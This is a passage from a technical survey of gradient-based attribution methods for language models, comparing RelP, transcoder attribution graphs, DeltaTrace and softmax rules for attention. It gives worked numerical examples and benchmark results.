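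| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A single bad score can bring a correlation close to zero even when the other scores are accurate. Suppose four components have true effects of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If a method scores the last three correctly but gives the first a score of 10/3, the correlation is zero. In the plots for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, the plain gradient's errors stand out at the first MLP, where Nanda had already found it unreliable. Much of the improvement may therefore come from that layer.

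RelP also did better on the residual stream in all eight models. This fits the earlier calculation for the final normalisation, where treating the vector's length as a constant raised the estimate from 4.5 to the true value of 6.

For attention outputs, the plain gradient's correlation with patching was already above 0.87 in six of the models, all but GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, so RelP had little room to improve on it. In those six, RelP changed the correlation by at most 0.032, and in GPT-2 Small it lowered it slightly. Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, also had RelP's lowest correlations throughout, but one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason.

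These Pearson correlations don't show whether the scores match the sizes of the effects, because doubling every score would leave the correlations unchanged. In these runs, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation and the activation functions, and applied the half rule in the Qwen2 and Gemma models, which have gated MLPs. The results support those rules. They provide no evidence about freezing attention, because the runs left the attention weights unfrozen.

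The same paper compares RelP with ten-step IG on sparse feature circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. It uses 300 prompts to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. RelP needed only one backward pass, and its circuits were about as faithful as IG's. RelP did better than IG when the components were neurons, and also when the feature circuits left out the attention and MLP error terms, which hold whatever the sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

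### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Results like that have led many researchers to train sparse autoencoders instead of tracing neurons directly. Arora and colleagues argue that neuron circuits looked large because earlier studies measured the wrong quantities and scored them with a weaker method.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four types of sentence. A typical pair is "The parents" and "The parent", and the output is the logit difference between "are" and "is". For each type, they scored components on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring components and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. In this test, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over the dataset. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit with its average values, which should remove almost all of the behaviour if the circuit is good. Circuit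 papers call this second measure completeness, but it is unrelated to whether scores add up to the right total.

Earlier studies treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just before the MLP's last matrix, and this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that these values work better because the activation function acts on each one separately. The last matrix then mixes them, so no single entry of the output has a special role.

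Replacing ten-step IG-activations with RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. Circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect results on both tests, though the model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token position. RelP also beat IG for most other kinds of component, but it didn't help with autoencoder features from the residual stream. On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLPs, RelP only tied with the plain gradient on average.

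Unlike the patching correlations, these results come from a replacement model with frozen attention weights. But Arora and colleagues applied all the rules together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. They also compared RelP with only ten steps of IG, which they describe as imprecise and noisy in deep models. More steps might have narrowed the gap.

They repeated the experiment without contrasting prompts, using a zero baseline to find the circuits. This is the setting in which the frozen scores have a guaranteed total, and is also closer to ordinary text, which rarely comes in matched pairs. RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG to reach the same faithfulness.

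### Direct and total effects

A list of neurons doesn't show how they interact. To score the edge from a source neuron s to a later target neuron t, Arora and colleagues use the gradient of the target's activation in the replacement model:

edge(s → t) = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

This is the part of the target's activation that comes from the source. To express it in units of the output, they divide by the target's activation and multiply by the target's own attribution score:

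flow(s → t) = edge(s → t) / aₜ · score(t)

If the target has an activation of 4 and a score of 0.6, and the source supplies 1 of the 4, the flow is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. Dividing by the activation also keeps the signs correct when a neuron has a negative activation but a positive effect on the output.

The gradient in the edge formula can measure either the direct effect of one neuron on another or the total effect. Suppose neuron A affects neuron C both directly and through neuron B, with B = 2A and C = A + 3B. If A is 1, then B is 2 and C is 7. The ordinary chain rule gives the total effect by adding up every route from A to C, so the edge from A to C scores 7. The edge from B to C scores 6, so the two edges into C sum to 13, which is more than C's value of 7 because the route through B is counted twice.

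A stop-gradient at the MLPs between source and target removes this double counting. The backward pass then treats B as a constant, so only A's direct effect on C remains. The edge from A to C scores 1 and the edge from B to C still scores 6, for a total of 7. The graph still shows A's influence through B, as the edges from A to B and from B to C.

Arora and colleagues compared both versions with ten-step IG. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored up to 500,000 edges between them, and kept the edges with the largest flows. RelP with stop-gradients did best, reaching over 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. They describe this as 10 per cent of the candidates, though 100,000 would be 20 per cent of 500,000. Either way, the edge circuit is far too large for a person to read, even though the list of important neurons is short.

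### Agreement with integrated gradients

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP to study how subject–verb agreement develops during training. They traced it in Pythia-1B and in ten separately trained copies of Pythia-410M, with prompts such as "The key to the cabinet". RelP took about 40 seconds to score every MLP neuron at one token position for 400 examples, while IG took about two minutes.

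Their version of RelP used a zero baseline and measured direct effects. They checked whether these choices, or freezing itself, affected which neurons ranked highest in Pythia-1B.

| Alternative method | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP with a contrasting prompt as baseline | 50 | 944 |
| RelP with total effects | 42 | 356 |
| Eight-step IG | 44 | Not given |

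RelP and IG shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, so freezing had little effect on which neurons ranked highest. In this model, the choice between direct and total effects mattered at least as much as the choice between frozen and true gradients. Yao and colleagues say neither kind of effect is clearly right for scoring neurons. Direct effects understate the influence of neurons that work through later MLPs, while total effects can count the same influence for several neurons.

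Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong, so Yao and colleagues also intervened on the model. They built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, choosing most of the neurons with RelP and a few with another method. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and IG. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the contrasting prompt moved the model's verb preference 83 per cent of the way to its preference on that prompt. Setting the activations to average values instead removed 78 per cent of the original preference.

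Lower in the ranking, the choice of neurons seems to matter much less. The top 1,024 neurons by direct effect and the top 1,024 by total effect share only about a third of their members. Yet when Yao and colleagues combined each set with the relevant attention heads, both circuits scored about 95 per cent or higher on the two intervention tests. High scores therefore do not show that a circuit's lower-ranked neurons are the right ones.

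### Steering the steps of a calculation

Arora and colleagues also used RelP to trace the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model can answer by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They traced the five highest logits back through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of those logits' total.

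This left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, written automatically from text that activates each neuron. They then sorted the 23 into six groups:

- Dallas
- Texas
- states in general
- the word "capital"
- "say a capital"
- "say Austin"

To test these labels, they multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 and ran the original model. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the group for states in general. The changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capital of a different state.

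They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron across 50 such questions, from zero to twice its normal activation. In most cases, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These tests ran in the original model, where the attention weights could change in response, so they are evidence about that model and not only about the frozen one. However, they chose the multiplier for each group by hand and selected the 23 neurons partly because those were easy to interpret. The tests support the roles of those neurons but leave most of the other 234 unexplained.

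*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and labelling. It uses frozen gradients to calculate which input tokens activate each neuron and which output words the neuron promotes. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models then write and grade a description of each group. On the state-capitals task, each label's grade was based on how well another model could use it to predict these profiles. For effects on the output, the average correlation was 0.81 with automatic labels and 0.65 with human ones. For the input tokens, both averaged about 0.78. These grades only measure how well the labels describe the frozen-gradient scores, so they can't show whether the scores are accurate.

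### Attribution graphs

The Dallas question came from researchers at Anthropic, who had traced it with learned features instead of neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, explains that MLPs make this difficult because a feature from a sparse autoencoder usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing one feature back to another through an MLP therefore means accounting for all of these functions.

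A transcoder avoids the problem by learning to imitate the whole MLP. It is an auxiliary network that takes the same input and predicts the MLP's output, using a small number of active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

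aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dᵏˡ aᵏ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the feature activations, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for having many active features.

To trace one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues turn this into a replacement model:

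1. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction.
2. Add an error term, equal to the real MLP output minus the prediction, and keep it constant.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values on that prompt.

The result reproduces every activation and logit on that prompt exactly. The attribution graph shows how its tokens, features, error terms and output logits affect each other. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the frozen gradient of the target's input, with stop-gradients at the MLPs. The weights are therefore direct effects, and the weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

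To measure influence through several steps, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges. If one feature supplies half of another's input, and the second supplies 0.4 of a logit's, the path has a strength of 0.2. With A as the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence over all paths is

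B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They use these values to remove unimportant parts of the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The resulting graphs still often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Errors from the transcoder and errors from freezing

A graph built this way can be wrong because the transcoder approximates the MLPs poorly or because freezing changes how the rest of the model responds. Neuron circuits avoid the first problem because they use the model's own activations, and they need no training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 GPU-hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,800 for the 9-billion-parameter version. But in their tests, the transcoder's features were easier to interpret than neurons.

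Ameisen and colleagues measured the transcoder's error separately by running it in place of the MLPs, without error terms and with attention working normally. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The modified model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, partly because small errors build up from layer to layer. The test also left out easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

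Error terms correct the output on the prompt, but they have no incoming edges, so they don't show where the missing activity came from. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

Even an accurate transcoder can compute its output differently from the original MLPs. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer that write directly to later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model does work through those steps, the graph misrepresents it. Adding error terms would not reveal the difference, because all the activations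 are correct on that prompt.

Errors from freezing don't show up on the original prompt either, so testing for them requires interventions.

### Do the graphs predict the original model?

Ameisen and colleagues first checked specific claims in their graphs. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one group of features computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The graph correctly predicted that only the last digit would change, but it did not predict the exact answer.

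These checks are weaker than they may appear, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They also held the attention weights at their original values, so the checks could not reveal errors caused by freezing attention. Arora and colleagues did not hold the attention weights fixed in their steering tests.

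In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues removed many features one at a time and compared the effects with the influence values from the graph. Influence predicted the effect on the model's output better than either a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. For effects of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence and the measured change was 0.72. This supports using graphs to decide which interactions to investigate, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

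A stricter test made the same change in the replacement model and the original, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. In layers further on, the replacement model's predictions of the effects' direction became gradually less accurate, while its predictions of their size could become completely wrong.

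Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes much of the error in size. Doubling a vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the real normalised output at (0.85, 1.13), but the frozen version gives (1.70, 2.26), so later layers receive a change that is already too large.

Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but their predictions about interventions were no better and in some respects slightly worse. A low reconstruction error on ordinary text is therefore not enough to show that a graph will predict what happens when a feature changes.

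## The case for secant slopes

When the baseline is a contrasting prompt, the scores from frozen gradients are no longer guaranteed to sum to the change in the real model's output between the two prompts. They sum to the change in the replacement model's output, which can be different.

Even for a single multiplication, the half rule's scores can fail to add up to the change in the product. Suppose u = 1 and v = 2 on the contrasting prompt, and u = 3 and v = 4 on the original. The product uv rises from 2 to 12, a change of 10. The half rule replaces the product with the linear function 2u + 1.5v, which equals 12 on the original prompt but 5 on the contrasting one, so its scores total 7.

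| Method | Slope for u | Slope for v | Score of u | Score of v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Half rule | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Secant slopes | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Secant slopes give the right total because they use both prompts. In a product, the slope for each factor is the average of the other factor over the two runs. From a baseline of zero, those averages would be 2 and 1.5, the same as the slopes of the half rule. The frozen slope of SiLU, SiLU(z)/z, is likewise the secant slope between 0 and z. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, that relevance propagation gives the same scores as secant slopes from a zero baseline if the network has no biases or multiplications and its activation functions output 0 at 0.

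Attribution scores can be useful even when their total is wrong. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP with contrasting prompts, its scores still correlated strongly with patching effects in most models. The total matters more for working out how much of a measured change each part accounts for.

### Carrying finite differences backward

Shrikumar and colleagues built their 2017 method, DeepLIFT, around this idea and tested it on digit images and DNA sequences. It has four steps:

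1. Run the network on the input and on a reference input, and record every activation in both runs.
2. Start at the output with a slope of 1 and work backward.
3. At a linear layer, multiply by the weights, as in ordinary backpropagation. At an activation function f, multiply by (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′), where z and z′ are its inputs in the two runs.
4. At each input, multiply the slope by the input's change.

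If z and z′ are almost equal, the program uses the ordinary derivative, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

For an operation with one input and one output, the secant slope is the average derivative along the path, by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

(f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) = ∫₀¹ f′(z′ + α(z − z′)) dα

The secant slope therefore gives the same score as IG without integration. For example, SiLU's output rises by 2, from −0.238 to 1.762, as its input goes from −2 to 2, so the secant slope is 1/2. The true slope at 2 predicts a change of 4.36, and the frozen slope predicts 3.52.

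The agreement with IG weakens as the number of operations grows. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT's rule as IG applied one layer at a time, and states that the two should give similar results only when a network has few layers. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of IG, especially in simple models. Language models have dozens of layers, so their secant scores may divide the total quite differently from IG.

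The early evidence for plain secant slopes was also mixed. Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 20 per cent of an image's pixels to turn one digit into another. The version of DeepLIFT that chose the best pixels treats positive and negative changes separately, and using plain secant slopes instead made the results worse. On DNA sequences, though, plain secant slopes in the early layers reduced noise.

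### Products of two changing quantities

DeepLIFT's rule for activation functions doesn't cover multiplication, and Ancona and colleagues found that the method failed in recurrent networks that multiply activations. They illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). Its output rises from 0 to 4 as the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 2). Secant slopes at the ReLUs, combined with ordinary derivatives at the product, give each input a score of 4, so the scores add up to 8 rather than the actual change of 4.

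Averaging each factor over the two runs corrects the total to 4 and gives each input 2. IG also gives a total of 4 but splits it into 2.67 and 1.33, because ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third of the path.

Transformers multiply activations together in every gated MLP and every attention head. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), an early application of DeepLIFT to the language model BERT, notes that attention complicates the method. A usable version for language models needs a rule for each of these products, and for softmax and normalisation.

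### DeltaTrace's question

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, supplies those rules. It explains which prompt tokens made a response more or less likely, where the response is text that the model has already written and can include its reasoning. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt followed by the response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens.
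2. Replace all the prompt tokens being explained with the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again.
3. Take the difference between the two log-probabilities, ΔF, as the total to divide.
4. Pass slopes backward from the log-probability to the embeddings, using activations from both runs.
5. Score each token by multiplying the slope at each entry of its embedding by that entry's change, and adding up the products.

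A positive score means the token supports the response, and a negative score means the token opposes it. If the scores total 0.69, the tokens together double the response's probability, since e^0.69 is about 2. Adding the scores for words gives scores for sentences or passages.

Both runs use the same response. If the reasoning copies a fact from the prompt, later response tokens can attend to the copy even when the original is masked. The fact's score therefore tends to come mainly from the place where the reasoning first states it.

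### Rules for attention, softmax and normalisation

**Attention.** Let P be a head's attention weights and V its values, with a bar for an average over the two runs and Δ for the original minus the reference. The change in the head's output is

Δ(PV) = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄

DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each value by the average of its weight over the two runs, and the change in each weight by the average of its value. Suppose only one position has a non-zero value. Its weight is 0.5 and its value is 1 in the reference run, and they are 0.9 and 3 in the original run. The output rises from 0.5 to 2.7, a change of 2.2. DeltaTrace attributes 0.7 · 2 = 1.4 of this to the value and 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 to the weight. Freezing the weight at 0.9 would attribute 1.8 to the value and leave the remaining 0.4 unattributed.

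Using averages is a choice, because the split between the value and the weight depends on which changes first. If the value changes first, it gets 1 and the weight gets 1.2. If the weight changes first, the value gets 1.8 and the weight gets 0.4. Both orders total 2.2, and DeltaTrace averages the two splits.

**Softmax.** The 0.8 credited to the weight then passes back to the raw attention scores z. The ordinary softmax derivative multiplies by the probability pᵢ. DeltaTrace uses the logarithmic mean of the two runs' probabilities instead:

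ℓᵢ = (pᵢ − pᵢ′) / (log pᵢ − log pᵢ′)

If mᵢ is the slope arriving at probability i, the slope passed to its raw score is ℓᵢ(mᵢ − m̄), where m̄ is the average of the slopes weighted by ℓ. To see why this is exact, write log pᵢ = zᵢ − a, where a is the normalising term that all positions share. The definition of ℓᵢ gives

Δpᵢ = ℓᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δa)

Probabilities sum to 1 in both runs, so their changes sum to 0 and Δa = Σⱼ ℓⱼΔzⱼ / Σⱼ ℓⱼ. Substituting this for Δa gives the rule.

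In the example, there are two positions and the raw scores go from (0, 0) to (2.197, 0). The logarithmic means are 0.681 and 0.249, and the slope for the first raw score is 0.364. Multiplying this slope by 2.197 gives 0.8, which is the full change. In the earlier saturated example, the rule also recovers the whole drop in attention weight, which the plain gradient almost entirely misses.

Credit then passes from the raw scores to the queries and keys, with each multiplied by the average of the other. The queries and keys receive no credit when attention is frozen.

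**Normalisation.** RMSNorm divides a vector h by its root mean square r. Treating this as a product of h and 1/r gives

Δ(h/r) = (average of 1/r) · Δh + h̄ · Δ(1/r)

Freezing leaves out the second term. A further identity writes Δ(1/r) as a weighted sum of the changes in h:

Δ(1/r) = −2(h̄ · Δh) / (d r r′(r + r′))

In the earlier example with h = (3, 4), freezing missed the second entry's effect of −0.566. DeltaTrace's rule gives the entry exactly that score.

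The same rule works badly from a zero baseline. With the same h and ε = 0.00001, it gives the two entries scores of 304 and −303. These sum to the correct 0.849 but are far larger in magnitude than even IG's scores of 4.49 and −3.65. Secant slopes therefore need a reference whose vectors have a reasonable length, such as EOS, which is a real token with its own embedding.

### Why the scores add up

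Each rule writes an operation's change in output exactly as a weighted sum of its changes in input. For an output v with inputs uⱼ, and matrices Dⱼ that hold the slopes,

Δv = Σⱼ Dⱼ Δuⱼ

If m is the slope arriving at v, then

m · Δv = Σⱼ (Dⱼᵀm) · Δuⱼ

The left side is the credit that reaches the operation, and the right side is the credit that leaves it. The backward pass starts with a slope of 1 at the log-probability, so the starting credit is ΔF. When several operations use the same activation, their slopes add. Repeating this step for each operation, back to the embeddings, gives token scores that sum to ΔF.

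Unlike with freezing, bias terms cause no trouble here. A bias has the same value in both runs, so it cancels from every difference.

DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one reverse pass, the same number as attribution patching. Its reverse pass takes more computation because each rule needs activations from both forward passes. To save memory, the program recomputes activations one layer at a time and handles attention in small blocks. This makes the extra memory grow in proportion to the length of the text, although the arithmetic for attention still grows with the square of the length. On 16 examples with the open model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and needed up to 18.8 GB of memory. FlashTrace, its main competitor, took 12.2 seconds and needed up to 21.5 GB.

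### Two deletion scores

Liang and colleagues evaluate the scores with a deletion test, which masks the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how quickly the response becomes less likely. *RISE* (2018) introduced this measure for images, removing pixels and calculating the area under the probability curve. A small area means a good explanation because the probability fell early.

For text, the program masks tokens with EOS in 20 steps. It rescales the response's log-probability so that the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, masked one at a time. If the scores after each masking are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the area under the score curve is 0.225. If a worse ranking gives 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, the area is 0.775.

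This measure, now called RISE after the paper, depends only on the order of the tokens. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out that adding the same constant to every token's score leaves the measure unchanged. Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), adds a penalty at each step equal to the gap between the remaining response score and the remaining share of the total attribution.

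Suppose the tokens in the first ranking above have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. After each deletion, the remaining shares are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the penalties are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. These penalties raise the area from 0.225 to 0.375. Scores of 7, 2, 1 and 0 would match the curve exactly and incur no penalty.

### Results on retrieval and reasoning

The tests used 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace, a method that Pan, Liu and colleagues designed for models that write long chains of reasoning (*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, 2026). FlashTrace scores a token by how much smaller the response's internal vectors would be without that token's contribution. It traces the answer back to the reasoning and then the reasoning back to the prompt, because reasoning tokens would otherwise get most of the credit. Pan and colleagues say the scores measure how much information a token passes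 on rather than its direct causal effect.

FlashTrace is a strong competitor. In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests models that read images, it had better RISE deletion scores than six other existing methods on the MMStar and MathVerse datasets.

The examples cover 13 tasks. In six, the model must retrieve numbers hidden in irrelevant text, and in four it must follow a chain of variable assignments. HotpotQA and MoreHopQA require combining facts, and MATH contains competition problems. Besides RISE and MAS, Liang and colleagues measured recall, the percentage of the known evidence that appears among the highest-scoring tokens. The table shows eight of the tasks, with AttnLRP representing relevance propagation. Lower RISE and higher recall are better.

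| Task | RISE: AttnLRP | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: DeltaTrace | Recall: AttnLRP | Recall: FlashTrace | Recall: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 2 keys | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 21.5% | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| Retrieve 4 keys | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 20.4% | 39.6% | 47.2% |
| Retrieve 8 keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| Retrieve 8 values of one key | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 | 15.9% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
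| Follow 10 assignments | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.140 | 77.3% | 83.4% | 90.5% |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – | – |

Of the seven methods tested, DeltaTrace had the best RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS on 11. Its largest gain in RISE over FlashTrace was on MATH. It also had the highest recall on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks.

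DeltaTrace lost on RISE only when the task was to retrieve several separate keys. With eight keys, it did worse than FlashTrace, AttnLRP and Information Flow Routes, an older tracing method, and its MAS was 0.605 against FlashTrace's 0.427. With four keys, Information Flow Routes had the best MAS. Yet DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence on these tasks than any other method, so recall and deletion can favour different methods. On HotpotQA, recall counts a question only if every supporting fact is in the top-ranked 30 per cent of the text. AttnLRP succeeded on 42 of 48 questions and DeltaTrace on 41, too small a difference to favour either.

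Results were similar on Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a running memory. DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by RISE and 12 by MAS, and raised HotpotQA recall from 58.3 to 95.8 per cent. It again lost by RISE on all three multiple-key tasks.

The deletion test suits DeltaTrace particularly well because it masks tokens with EOS and starts and ends at the same two prompts that DeltaTrace compares. AttnLRP was also at a disadvantage. Its RISE figures match those of Pan and colleagues, who used AttnLRP to explain only the answer tokens, while the test also measures the probability of the reasoning.

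The comparison with six other methods did not include IG, RelP or the plain gradient multiplied by the same change in embeddings. Some of DeltaTrace's advantage could therefore come from explaining the whole response against a masked prompt rather than from its secant slopes. Running the plain gradient and RelP on the same two prompts would separate these explanations. The backward pass computes a slope for every activation, so DeltaTrace could also score heads and neurons, but Liang and colleagues tested it only on input tokens.

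## Must credit pass through the attention weights?

Freezing the attention weights gives all the credit to the values that a head moves and none to the queries and keys that determine where it attends. When Ali and colleagues introduced the rule, they noted that it disconnects the query position from the head's output, which gives that position a score of zero through that head.

Given the prompt "Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in Oslo. Alice lives in", an attention head at the last position might copy "Oslo" into the answer. If the attention weights are frozen, "Oslo" gets credit because the head moved its value. The second "Alice" gets no credit through this head, even though the head would have copied "Rome" if that word had been "Bob".

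Freezing the attention weights conserves total credit and avoids the softmax derivative, which can be close to zero even when attention matters a great deal. But it gives no credit to the selection of where to attend, which is most of the computation in a task like this one. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) object in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that stopping at the attention weights "discards potentially crucial information". The alternative is to send some credit back through the softmax, but this is difficult.

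### Two ways the softmax gradient vanishes

Let zⱼ be the raw score of position j, pⱼ its attention weight and F the output being explained. Let gⱼ = ∂F/∂pⱼ, the rate at which F rises as position j gains weight. Raising zⱼ raises pⱼ at the rate pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and lowers every other weight pₖ at the rate pₖpⱼ. The chain rule then gives

∂F/∂zⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ pₖpⱼgₖ

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − pⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

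∂F/∂zⱼ = pⱼ · Σₖ≠ⱼ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When one score dominates, all the raw scores get a gradient near zero. If position 1 has nearly all the weight, every pₖ in its sum is close to 0, and for any other position, the factor pⱼ in front is close to 0. This happened in the earlier two-token example with a gap of 8.

**Two positions with the same value share the attention.** Suppose the raw scores are 10, 10 and 0, the values are 1, 1 and 0, and F is the head's output, so gⱼ is the value at position j. In the gradient for the first score, the comparison with the second position contributes nothing, because 1 − 1 = 0. The comparison with the third contributes almost nothing, because that position's weight is only 0.00002. The gradient is therefore about 0.00001.

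| Positions removed | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49999, 0.49999, 0.00002 | 0.99998 |
| First | 0, 0.99995, 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| Second | 0.99995, 0, 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing either position alone barely changes the output, because the softmax shifts its weight to the other, but removing both eliminates the output. Patching one key at a time would also miss this joint effect, as with the earlier OR gates.

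Edin and colleagues call the effect attention self-repair. They prove that if all positions with a weight above some small ε have the same g, the gradient at each of them is at most ε · pⱼ · Σ|gⱼ − gₖ|, where the sum runs over the remaining positions. To look for the effect in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, they took the most important 1 per cent of attention weights and kept cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal g. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. The counts depend on the thresholds, which they chose only to get a set of examples they could plot.

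### Recomputing the attention exactly

For queries, the attention correction in AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues designed for saturated attention, works as follows:

1. Run both prompts. Store the queries from the contrasting prompt, and the keys and attention weights from the original.
2. Combine each contrasting query with the original keys, and compute the attention weights that result.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the ordinary gradient at that weight, and add up the products.

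For keys, AtP* changes one key at a time and recompute the weights of every query that can attend to it. A naive implementation takes computation that grows with the cube of the prompt's length, while the efficient version grows with the square. The query and key corrections together take less computation than two forward passes. On a prompt about which country a city is in, these corrections accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement in ranking Pythia-12B's attention components.

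The correction captures the whole change in weight when a dominant score falls. It doesn't help when two keys share the attention, because it estimates the effect of patching one key, and that effect is tiny. A patched query, however, can change every raw score at once. If a new query brought the scores 10, 10 and 0 to zero, the output would fall from nearly 1 to 2/3, and the recomputation would give the full drop. DeltaTrace's softmax rule can also capture such joint changes, because it compares two complete runs.

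AtP* applies the correction only when it scores the queries and keys themselves. An earlier neuron that affects the output by changing those queries still gets its score from the ordinary softmax gradient.

### AttnLRP's Taylor rule

AttnLRP sends credit all the way back. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, first apply the half rule to the product of weights and values, so half the credit goes to the weights. If weight j receives an amount Rⱼ, its raw score gets

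zⱼ · (Rⱼ − pⱼ · Σₖ Rₖ)

A second half rule divides this equally between the query and the key.

The rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion of the softmax, and it doesn't conserve total credit. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax over N zeros returns 1/N for each position, not 0, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They treat that part as a bias that absorbs credit. They also found that most earlier rules that enforce conservation at the softmax can become numerically unstable. Freezing the attention weights conserves total credit without that instability, but in their view it avoids the problem of attributing a nonlinear operation.

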